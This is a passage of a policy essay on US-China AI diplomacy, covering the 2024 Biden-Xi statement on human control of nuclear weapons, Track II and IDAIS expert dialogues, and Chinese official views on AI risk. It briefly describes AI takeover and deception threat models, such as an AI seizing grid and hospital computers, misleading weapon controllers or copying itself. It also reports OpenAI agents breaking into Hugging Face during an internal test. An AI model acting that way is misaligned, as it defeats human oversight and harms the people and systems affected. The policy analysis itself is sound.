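The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) contains three statements on AI. The leaders first called for action on AI's risks, safer systems, more international cooperation and "AI for good for all". They then affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Finally, they stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner".

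The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has a nearly identical sentence about nuclear weapons, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. It also includes the lines about international cooperation and AI for good, but leaves out those about the risks of AI systems, AI safety and caution with military AI.

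The omission lasted about three and a half hours. Just after noon, the Chinese Foreign Ministry posted a second account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). It included all the missing points in wording close to the American version, including the need to "deal with risks of AI systems" and "make AI safer". So the omission doesn't show that Beijing rejected those points. At most, it suggests that they mattered less to whoever wrote the first account than the nuclear sentence did.

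The sentence on nuclear weapons does not contain the word "AI" in either government's readout, so readers have to infer it from the surrounding sentences. Xinhua, China's state news agency, made the link explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which reports that the leaders want human control "instead of AI" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's longer Chinese report, by Han and Yang, puts the nuclear rule in the same sentence as the two countries' dialogue on governing AI.

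The American text had also changed since Woodside. In 2023 it said the leaders wanted to address the risks of "advanced" AI systems through talks between the two governments. The 2024 Lima text dropped the word "advanced" and did not mention further talks on AI, so it did not commit the two sides to another meeting like the one in Geneva. It is hard to know whether anyone argued over removing the word, but the general language on AI became weaker in the same year that the two sides added a specific rule.

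### What the sentence leaves out

The rule covers only the decision whether to use a nuclear weapon and leaves out much of what leads up to that decision.

Militaries already automate some of this work. According to The Generation, the United States uses automation in its early-warning systems for detecting attacks, mostly older programs that follow rules written by people. Suppose a newer and less predictable system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack, and the president has ten minutes to respond. The United States keeps its promise because the president makes the decision, but if the president has no other evidence, the AI has come close to making it. The same could happen if an AI system draws up a list of targets and a person approves it without time to check.

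Sullivan's phrase from June 2023, "command, control and deployment", would have covered more than the Lima accord does, because command and control is the whole system through which leaders receive warnings, consult each other and send orders. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord as a promise to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan might have liked such a promise, but the two presidents agreed to less. His own later summaries are also stronger than the text. On Amanpour and Company's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he said the two countries had agreed to ensure, as a matter of policy, that they would never hand the decision to an AI, whereas in Lima they affirmed only a "need" for human control over it.

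Only the line about prudence covers conventional weapons, although a war that ends with nuclear weapons would probably start with conventional ones. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Remler and Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says such a war might start, for example, with an AI system launching a cyberattack against the wrong target or one country's unmanned ship colliding with the other's. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* argues that limits on AI in conventional weapons would be far harder to agree on than the nuclear rule.

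The rule also does not cover loss of control in general. Either country may build any AI system, however powerful, as long as it does not put that system in charge of a nuclear launch. An AI that people could no longer shut down might do enormous damage without nuclear weapons, for example by taking over the computers that run power grids and hospitals. It might also deceive the people who control the weapons. The general sentence about "the risks of AI systems" could cover these dangers, or it could refer only to smaller ones, such as chatbots that give bad medical advice.

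Neither side can check that the other complies. An inspector would have to examine the software of a nuclear command system, which both militaries would be very reluctant to show a rival, and engineers could change the software after the inspector left. The governments also did not define "human control". An officer who reviews the evidence and then gives an order has it, but people could disagree about whether an officer with thirty seconds to cancel an order prepared by a machine does. Stokes and Remler want experts from both countries to settle what the promise means in practice, but nobody in Lima arranged for those experts to meet.

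### Easy to accept and slow to negotiate

Scharre had called strict human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear". The bar is low because presidents have little reason to give a machine such an important decision. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone doing so.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that neither country kept people in charge of nuclear weapons because the other promised to do so. Each thought it was a good idea for its own reasons and said so at a meeting. On their account, the negotiators bargained over the timing and setting of the announcement, and compliance was never in question. Each side prefers restraint whatever the other does, so this is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game, and the statement did not need verification.

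They may overstate this a little. A government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might see some use in a system that could retaliate without them, especially if it had fewer missiles than its rival. Its restraint would then depend partly on what it thought the rival was planning, and a public promise from the rival would give it some reassurance. But there is no sign that this worry shaped the 2024 talks, and a promise that nobody can check would do little to relieve it.

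Sullivan argues that the sentence mattered because it was hard to get, given China's suspicion of American proposals and its ties to Russia. On serious security questions, he says, "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit" with the Chinese government. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called it "a big victory" for Biden.

Sullivan's claims on the day were more modest. He told reporters that you "need to start somewhere" and build from basic principles. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" about AI or nuclear weapons. He also distinguished reducing nuclear risk, by which he meant avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. He predicted no further steps, and when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance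 that Donald Trump would honor the agreement, he replied, "No, obviously not."

By 2026 he described Lima to the Los Angeles Times as "a breaking of the seal" which showed that the two countries could do something together about AI. He said he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found them uninterested. Stokes and Remler report that China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but that the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks had followed by May 2026. Nothing further had therefore come of the Lima agreement for about eighteen months. That may reflect the change of president more than any weakness in the agreement, but the agreement was also easy to neglect because it came with no further meetings.

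### What kind of precedent is it?

The Lima agreement supports one part of the shared-threat message, that rivals can agree on a danger while competing on everything else. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that Xi attacked American export controls at the same meeting with the phrase "small yard, high fences". Biden defended the controls, and Sullivan said he would urge the next administration to keep them. The same dispute had dominated the talks in Geneva. In Lima the two sides still issued their statement on nuclear weapons despite the dispute, so China does not always demand chips in return for agreeing to a limit on AI.

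But China gave up nothing by accepting this limit, and Beijing might well demand something in return for accepting one that required a sacrifice. Two governments learn little about each other's willingness to make sacrifices when both promise not to do something that neither wanted to do. Under a limit on superintelligence, each country would give up a chance at an enormous advantage and would need to know that the other had done the same. Sullivan points out that private companies build American AI, and that the same model that speeds up scientific research may help with an attack. Limiting superintelligence could require a president to tell companies to stop profitable projects, while refusing to let a machine launch missiles does not.

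The statement also does not show that the two governments fear the same thing. It would be acceptable to someone who expects superintelligence to escape human control, someone who thinks that idea is science fiction but knows that software has bugs, or a leader who does not want to share his authority. Chinese delegates had treated runaway AI as an academic concern six months earlier, and they could still have held that view in Lima. The statement addresses a danger closer to an accident that sets off a military crisis than to the loss of control that most worries people like Connor Leahy.

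Analysts who want more cooperation would build on the nuclear pledge in different ways. Sullivan wants sustained talks between senior officials, which would eventually cover terrorists, financial crashes and AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. China Books Review's *Before parity* treats the pledge as a basis for practical steps, even while the conditions for broad agreement are missing. Stokes and Remler would focus mainly on military affairs, which they call the "most tractable" part of the subject. They also warn that Beijing has a poor record of keeping bilateral promises, citing a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. That is a reason for caution about any later agreement that relies on China's word when China could gain by cheating.

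MacCarthy and Schonander think Lima is a good model because it required so little. They want the two governments to exchange methods for testing AI models and reducing their risks, without either making its precautions depend on the other's. They reject the more ambitious goal of Chris McGuire, another former Biden official, who wants agreements that put some constraints on AI development in China and modest ones on development in the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander's approach would probably produce results sooner, but precautions that each country takes on its own would do little to reduce the danger of a race.

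Singer is more hopeful about discussing extreme risks, but he bases that hope on newer safety research in China and does not mention the nuclear statement. He also wants Washington to keep refusing to trade chips for safety promises. This seems the right way to treat the Lima statement, which is good evidence that Chinese leaders will sign a sensible AI rule proposed by Americans but shows almost nothing about what they would give up to prevent a disaster.

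Extending the same promise to early warning would be a somewhat harder test. Unlike the 2024 statement, such an agreement would require each military to reveal something about how its warning systems use AI, and might require it to forgo a faster system because it was less reliable. Each side would still benefit if the other's machines raised fewer false alarms.

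## What have unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts achieved?

In spring 2024, shortly before the official talks in Geneva, a group of American and Chinese experts reported agreeing that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts had been meeting since 2019 in a Track II dialogue, where private experts talk without speaking for their governments. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima that November, and some of the experts count this as a success of their own. It is easier to show that they kept discussing AI while official talks had lapsed, and that they wrote definitions and proposals for officials to use. It is much less clear whether officials used them.

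### How the talks work

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs this dialogue with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for it, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The participants include scholars and former officials. Fu Ying, who chaired the Tsinghua center, was once China's vice foreign minister. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team, ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden.

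The teams usually meet in third countries, and for more than a year they published nothing. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, write that the first three rounds stayed confidential until December 2020. John Allen, a retired general, was then president of Brookings. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that privacy reduced the pressure, and that dinners and side conversations built trust.

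Before the early rounds, the teams also exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thinks these had more effect than most of what the teams wrote. If each country believes the other does not understand the dangers and will skip safeguards, each has a reason to skip its own. The memos weakened that reason, at least for the people who read them. An assurance game requires the same kind of reassurance on a larger scale.

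The people who read the memos do not run either country, but R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) how an idea might reach those who do. Officials don't have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of every question, so they rely on outside experts to look for possible agreements. They can then adopt an idea or drop it, with what Edelman calls "total deniability". This is useful when a government wants to explore an offer without making one. It also makes the experts' influence hard to prove, because a government need not say where it got an idea.

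### The scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more public. Computer scientists and governance experts from China and several Western countries issue a statement at the end of each meeting. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research group FAR.AI, has hosted the meetings with various partners. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) describes the first meeting, in October 2023, as producing a joint strategy to reduce the risks of AI.

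The best-known statement came from the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Beijing Academy of AI was co-host, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), and those attending included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua dean who has also won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 experts behind the statement. In the text, which the policy database AGORA lists as *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they propose five limits:

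- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- It should not act to gain undue power or influence.
- It should not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- It should not be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- It should not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other limits.

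The signers justified these limits by presenting dangerous AI as a threat to both countries. They recalled that scientists and governments had worked together "in the depths of the cold war" to avert a nuclear catastrophe, as quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Their statement was also more specific than *Pacing the Frontier*, signed two years later, because it separated AI's help with weapons from loss of control over AI.

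Even so, some of the limits are looser than they sound. The limit on self-improvement allows a company's AI to do most of the work of building its successor as long as a person approves and takes part, so it would permit much of the automated research that now worries people inside AI companies. The limit on cyberattacks is stricter because it covers what a system can do, even if it never does it. Depending on how much harm counts as serious, Anthropic's Mythos and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face have arguably crossed this limit, which neither company had promised to observe.

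The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with enforcement. The participants made three proposals. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) puts emergency preparedness first: national AI safety authorities would agree to register powerful models, report incidents and plan for emergencies. Second, developers would have to make a strong case that a model was safe before releasing it if its abilities exceeded certain thresholds. Third, independent researchers would work on ways for countries to check one another's claims about safety. These proposals are more useful to a government than the Beijing limits because they assign tasks to particular institutions.

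Hinton, Yao and others met again in Shanghai in July 2025. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the meeting was about misalignment, meaning AI pursuing unintended aims. The participants asked developers for assurances of safety and called for research into systems that are safe by design. Their hardest request to meet was for governments to agree on limits that outsiders could verify.

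### What Brookings and Tsinghua worked out

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have concentrated on military AI. In the first rounds, they discussed which targets and training data should be off-limits, how to keep people in charge of weapons, and what part the two countries should play in setting international rules. The Chinese side suggested sorting weapons into five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated. Fu and Allen report that by the end of 2020, both teams had affirmed that AI weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human control.

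They then found that they lacked a common vocabulary. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, told the Brookings webinar that official talks offered an encouraging example, since five nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of discussion. The AI teams wrote separate glossaries instead, so that readers could compare them, and both sides published their first versions in August 2024. In Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

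Some of the American definitions would help to fill gaps in the Lima agreement, which left "human control" undefined. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) sets three conditions for "meaningful human control":

- The people operating a weapon make informed and conscious decisions about using it.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that its use is lawful.
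- Engineers have tested the weapon, and its operators have the training to control it.

An officer with thirty seconds to cancel an order prepared by a machine would probably fail at least the second of these.

The American team also distinguishes catastrophic from existential risk. A catastrophe permanently harms at least 20 percent of one nation's people, or makes at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An existential disaster does the same to the whole world. The distinction is useful because it roughly separates dangers that both countries share from those that might strike only one, though the thresholds are arbitrary and the one for "existential" is far below extinction.

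The side-by-side definitions are not an agreement, but Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who worked on the project, defends them as a way to find out where the two sides see risks differently. That seems worthwhile, since an undefined phrase in a treaty can hide a disagreement until it matters.

The experts also used war games to discuss sensitive subjects. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, began with simple hypotheticals in which AI might set off a conventional weapon by accident, spread disinformation or play a part in the use of nuclear weapons. The exercises later became full war games, with Americans and Chinese on the same team. Schneider never revealed which country had suffered the accident, so that players would consider what either government might do. She also noticed that the two sides proposed different scenarios, which showed what each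 feared most.

Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert on cybersecurity, remembered that nobody in the games wanted events to get out of control, and that almost everyone stressed keeping humans in the loop. The games' design weakens this as evidence of a common outlook. Schneider acknowledged that she had designed them to bring out shared dangers, and that games can also be designed around competition. The same players might have agreed on much less if the scenario had offered one side a decisive advantage.

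Members of both teams later wrote a joint paper on how an AI accident could lead to war. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides such a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. Suppose a software fault makes one country's drone fire on the other's ship, killing sailors. The fault is the initiation, the shot is the action and the deaths are the effect. The other country must then decide how to respond without knowing whether anyone ordered the shot. If it responds with AI weapons of its own, those may fail too.

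Kahl's contribution to the paper contains the most practical ideas. He suggests that the two countries agree on a list of failure types, procedures for contacting each other when a military AI system does something unintended, and ways to detect faked voices or messages on crisis lines. He also proposes adding to the Lima commitment a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. This would be harder for both governments to keep than the promise they made in Lima, because a military might see an advantage in breaking it.

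Kahl does not claim that all this would be easy to check. The same software may run on civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI can look exactly like one that does not. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua adds in his reply that the person supposedly in control of a system often does little more than give formal approval. He wants governments to be able to show that human control is genuine, but does not explain how they could do so without revealing military secrets.

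### What can be traced to the talks?

The participants' strongest claim is about human control of nuclear launches, which Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima. Kahl told the webinar in January 2025 that this was one of the areas of agreement to come out of the dialogue, and that he and his colleagues were proud of the two leaders' endorsement. Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, went further and said that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

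Forrest is almost certainly wrong about the glossary. The teams published it less than three months before Lima, and American officials had been negotiating the nuclear sentence for much longer than that. Kahl's claim is more careful, but the timing gives it little support either. Nuclear weapons were not among the points of agreement that Fu and Allen listed in December 2020. The experts agreed on the principle sometime between then and spring 2024. During the same period, Washington announced it as American policy and Sullivan suggested that other nuclear powers adopt it. The American team may therefore have been following its own government.

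The dialogue's influence is plausible but undocumented. If it made a difference, it probably did so in Beijing, where well-connected scholars at Tsinghua could have told suspicious officials that the American proposal was harmless. But the people who credit the dialogue took part in it or paid for it, and Sullivan, in his own account of the negotiation, credits meetings between senior officials.

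There is even less evidence that unofficial talks led to the incident channel, the direct line on which Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced plans for it before Trump and Xi met. Participants in unofficial talks had recommended something similar. The Venice statement included incident reporting, and in a collection of essays from Tsinghua, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao called in June 2026 for better communication about major AI incidents. But officials could have copied the idea of a hotline from the Cold War, and the alarm about Mythos that spring gave them a strong reason to want one.

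The official talks in Geneva in 2024 cast doubt on how well unofficial talks between experts prepare the way for diplomats. A writer for the website China-US Focus credits unofficial dialogues with laying "an important foundation" for direct talks between the governments. But the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met nine times before Geneva, and the official delegations still talked past each other. The experts could supply ideas but could not make either government agree on an agenda. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the dialogue, calls the official meeting "shambolic" and blames a lack of diplomatic preparation.

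Wider international contact may have had more effect inside China. The Carnegie Endowment traces the origins of CnAISDA, the country's AI safety body, to a few Chinese scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s, and describes how their interest developed as senior Chinese figures joined international discussions. Its examples are the British government's 2023 AI safety summit and a public statement on the risk of extinction, neither of which was a Track II dialogue. The Beijing and Venice meetings may have helped too, since they gave Chinese scientists more contact of this kind, but their effect would be hard to separate from the rest.

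The documented achievement of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is that it has kept going. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao finds it remarkable that the two governments went more than two years after Geneva without another official meeting on AI. The experts held at least three rounds in that time, and had held fourteen in total by June 2026. New sanctions made the meetings harder, Xiao admits, but did not end them. When Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks, each country had people who already knew their counterparts and had argued with them about the details.

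### Objections to the talks

The published work of Chinese participants gives some support to the common worry that they cannot disagree with their government. In her June 2026 essay, Xiao praises China's openness to dialogue and asks Washington for "a shift in mindset", but she asks nothing comparable of Beijing. The Chinese experts do disagree with one another about technology, which is a safer subject than whether Beijing's policy is wrong. At the Brookings webinar, Lu said he did not believe current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, while Xiao described a fierce debate on the question among Chinese scientists.

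Defenders of the talks can reply that an expert close to the Chinese government is a good guide to what it might accept. This is a fair answer if the purpose is to explore a deal. But because of that closeness, when Chinese experts agree that a danger is serious, an American official should be slow to treat their view as independent evidence. A scholar with complete freedom to criticize Beijing, however, would probably have little chance of influencing it.

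The scientific dialogues have the opposite weakness, because many of those who attend are already convinced of the danger. Yao signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to the profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Researchers who worry about uncontrollable AI are more likely to travel to a meeting about it than those who dismiss the idea, so 24 signatures are weak evidence of what most American or Chinese scientists believe. They do show that eminent people in both countries share this worry, which could still matter if officials at home listen to them.

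This objection is less of a problem for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Hass said his Chinese colleagues had been more skeptical than the Americans that artificial general intelligence would arrive soon, or at all. Schneider answered that leaders' beliefs matter more than whether those beliefs are correct, because a leader who thinks a machine has general intelligence may trust it with decisions about war. People who disagree about superintelligence can work together on that danger.

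A more practical fear is that meetings will leak technology or give Chinese participants a chance to lobby American companies. In April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic officials at a conference in Singapore and pressed the company to give Beijing access to Mythos. Anthropic refused. Semafor credits The New York Times with the story, and La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* gives a long account. The Carnegie Endowment had organized the conference, where many sessions dealt with how each country regulates AI at home. The request came outside those sessions and was not an official Chinese government demand.

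The approach alarmed White House officials. Some saw it as a sign that Beijing would try every possible route to the most powerful American model, and American officials thought the Chinese government had almost certainly approved and directed the message. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy said he was not familiar with the exchange. Matt Sheehan, who organized the conference for Carnegie, would not discuss the conversations but said experts from the two countries must keep talking about the risks of AI.

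The request drew on the idea of a common danger. Chinese officials argue that they need such models to find weaknesses in their critical infrastructure before attackers do, and Anthropic had already given Mythos to the US government and more than 40 companies and organizations for that purpose. But a model that finds weaknesses in Chinese networks can also find them in American ones. A sincere request for help with defense would therefore look the same as an attempt to acquire a weapon, and Anthropic had good reason to refuse either.

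No technology leaked, so the episode is better evidence of lobbying than of theft. It also shows that the two governments' suspicions can damage the talks. The participants had agreed not to attribute what they heard in Singapore, yet word of an approach made on the sidelines reached the White House and then the newspapers. Chinese experts may be more guarded at the next meeting, and American companies may hesitate to send anyone.

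MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping access to American models off the agenda of official talks. Organizers of unofficial talks could adopt the same rule, though it would not have prevented a conversation in a hotel corridor. They can do more by keeping technical secrets out of the discussion. Under Kahl's proposal for exchanging methods of testing military AI, for example, each side would describe its procedures without handing over code.

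## Does the Chinese government see the same danger?

The Chinese scientists who signed statements with Hinton and Bengio do not speak for their government. The government's own publications show that it worries a good deal about AI, and some name loss of control as a risk. But the article Americans most often cite as proof is mainly about something else.

### The spy chief's article

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the article on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. According to the Los Angeles Times, he warned that "runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control", and an unnamed American official said the assessment accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. The newspaper's account would strongly support the shared-threat message if it matched what Chen wrote.

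It doesn't match the six risks that he lists. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, gives them in the original:

- **Political security:** "hostile forces" use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors and turn people against the government.
- **Cyberattacks:** models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it cheap to find software weaknesses and attack China's critical infrastructure.
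- **Espionage:** foreign intelligence agencies collect secrets with AI, and careless Chinese users give them away by typing them into foreign products.
- **Monopoly:** leading countries use export controls, industry standards and closed models to hold others back in the name of national security.
- **Social order:** algorithms spread bias, automated decisions leave nobody clearly responsible, and the law falls behind.
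- **War:** AI has moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, as in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel.

In most of these cases, people or governments do the harm with AI that obeys them. Chen comes closest to describing loss of control, where nobody controls the AI, in his discussion of social order. He mentions "black box" algorithms there, but that worry applies to a bank's lending software as much as to a swarm of agents. He also mentions open-source agents, including a popular one nicknamed "Lobster", which outsiders can take over remotely, but an agent taken over this way is still under a person's control.

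The threat to the party is that its enemies will use AI to deceive the public. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, gave The New York Times the example of a fake announcement by Xi that spreads before anyone can deny it. The Times article, published in Spanish by Infobae as *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), contrasts Chen's concerns with the American debate about AI escaping human control.

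Chen's first remedy is the party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and of data, according to UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*. He also wants a platform to monitor AI risks, research on the dangers of new technology, and more international cooperation. The platform might help catch a runaway system, but he does not want AI development to slow down. In Cowhig's (2026) English translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls for "a systemic leap" in China's AI capabilities and treats security as the "baseline requirement".

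Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that the article appeared a day after Amodei's essay but did not mention the calls to slow down. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concluded that Beijing sees AI safety through "a lens of rivalry" and will never trade political security for an international safety deal. Gao is guessing when he says "never", but his reading fits the Chinese text better than the reading that the article warns about runaway AI. The American official may still be right that Chen revealed what Xi's government privately thinks. If so, the government mainly fears what its enemies will do with AI.

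### Official texts that mention loss of control

Less famous documents provide better evidence for the shared-threat message. In September 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework lists among its long-term risks the possibility that AI will acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. That is very close to what Leahy and Hinton fear. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. But the framework is guidance, not law, and a technical committee can list a remote danger without the country's leaders giving it much thought.

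Xi's own statements are stronger evidence that the government sees the danger. In July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that, Chan told the Los Angeles Times, mentioned technological loss of control as a risk. According to People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026), Xi asked how people should live with machines once they begin to think, and how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions. Chan also said that loss of control was appearing more often in official speeches and documents, and that China was watching incidents like the Hugging Face break-in very closely.

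Xi also told the conference to strengthen awareness of risk and "ensure safety and controllability". State media have since repeated the phrase, first in the title of a Xinhua commentary that July, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), and again in December in People's Daily's *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026). This makes it hard to argue that loss of control is only a foreign idea picked up by a few Chinese scientists. It is less clear what Xi would do about loss of control, since neither a question nor a slogan commits him to any limit.

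The Chinese government stated its priorities more explicitly in a May 2025 white paper on national security, the State Council Information Office's *新时代的中国国家安全*. One heading calls for putting political security first. A chapter on what security policy should protect lists the party's ruling position and the socialist system first, and the safety of emerging fields last of five.

Chinese officials also have an economic reason to care about AI safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, argues in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that the AI industry can grow sustainably only if safety is built into its development. It adds that defenses against AI risks are still at an exploratory stage and that testing is becoming harder. Someone who wants AI used in every factory can accept all of this without expecting a superintelligence to escape human control.

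### What Beijing already controls

China regulates the release of AI models more tightly than the United States does. Under interim rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Los Angeles Times compares China's process with the loose federal framework that the Trump administration came to support in summer 2026.

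This gives advocates of cooperation useful evidence that Beijing can restrain its companies, but less evidence of why it would. The 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. They also exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a Chinese company would not have needed approval under these rules for an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Amadori's complaint that rules about public release come too late applies to China as well.

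Newer measures are broader. Since January 2026 the amended Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and computing power and to strengthening risk monitoring and supervision. The legal scholar Zou (2026), in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, writes that companies can be fined up to 10 million yuan (well over $1 million) if they neglect their cybersecurity duties and the results are especially serious. In September 2026 China's highest court told judges to consider an AI system's degree of autonomy, among other factors, when deciding who is responsible for harm.

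That is a small step toward dealing with AI that acts by itself, but a court can only assign blame after the harm is done. Zou's main examples are fraudsters who imitate faces and voices, which suggests that everyday abuse is still the more pressing concern. A rule requiring Chinese companies to test, before even internal use, whether their most capable models could escape would be much better evidence of a shared fear than another speech.

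### What the Foreign Ministry rejected

On 14 September, a day after Chen's article appeared, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the American calls for a slowdown. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" serve nobody's interest. In English, this sounds like a dismissal of the danger itself.

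The Chinese wording is more ambiguous. Sputnik's *中国外交部：散播各种威胁叙事只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) reports that Guo criticized people who spread various kinds of "threat narratives". It also includes the reporter's question, which mentioned both the proposed slowdown and a claim that China's strength in AI could endanger American security. Xinhua's English report omits the claim about China. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* includes it and also reports that Guo referred to "threat narratives". So he could have been objecting to the idea that China is a threat, the idea that AI is a threat, or both.

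Guo called on everyone to promote "open and inclusive" development, which hardly endorses a pause. But he didn't say whether AI should slow down, so news reports that China rejected a slowdown go further than his words. State media were more direct. In its attack on Amodei's essay, *Global Times* argued that restrictions on AI could serve to limit China's technological progress, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

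That suspicion was reasonable, because Amodei had paired his proposed slowdown with tighter controls on chips. Even a government that badly wanted the Americans to slow down might not have welcomed a plan designed to keep it behind. So Guo's answer is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks about losing control of AI, and better evidence that the shared-threat message is harder to accept when the same essay presents China as a menace.

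### Open models and export controls

Beijing's promotion of open models is harder to reconcile with a serious fear of losing control of AI. The developer of an open model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download it, run it and remove its safeguards. If the model later proves dangerous, nobody can recall the copies. In July Xi urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that he has since proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and India.

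Xi may think that today's open models are not dangerous enough to withhold. Open models also reduce other countries' dependence on American companies. Chen lists closed models among the tools leading countries use to hold others back, and in the same article he worries about security flaws in open-source agents. Beijing could keep promoting most open models while agreeing to withhold the few that could help someone make a virus, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Whether it agrees to do so would be a fair test of how seriously it takes misuse.

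Chinese officials also tend to connect AI safety with export controls, as they did in Geneva in 2024. In June 2026, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for a "non-discriminatory environment for AI development", according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). Bloomberg notes that Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in his July speech.

Chen puts technology controls on the same list as cyberattacks and espionage. If he means it, a Chinese delegate who answers a question about AI risk by complaining about chip controls may think he is staying on the subject. Americans often treat such complaints as a bargaining tactic, and they may be one. If the complaints are sincere, the Americans would still have no reason to give up the controls, but they should expect the subject to return however often they rule it out.

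Dong Ting, who worked on the Tsinghua glossary, has a good explanation for these mismatched lists in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025). She argues that countries and companies promote accounts of risk that suit their own interests, so defining the danger has become part of the competition. Beijing counts American export controls among the risks, and Anthropic counts a Chinese lead. Dong considers the argument over definitions a useful way to learn about an uncertain technology, but that seems optimistic when each side defines the other as the problem.

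### Two meanings of control

Americans who worry about losing control of AI usually ask whether people can correct a system or switch it off. The Communist Party also asks whether it remains in charge of the people, companies and information around that system.

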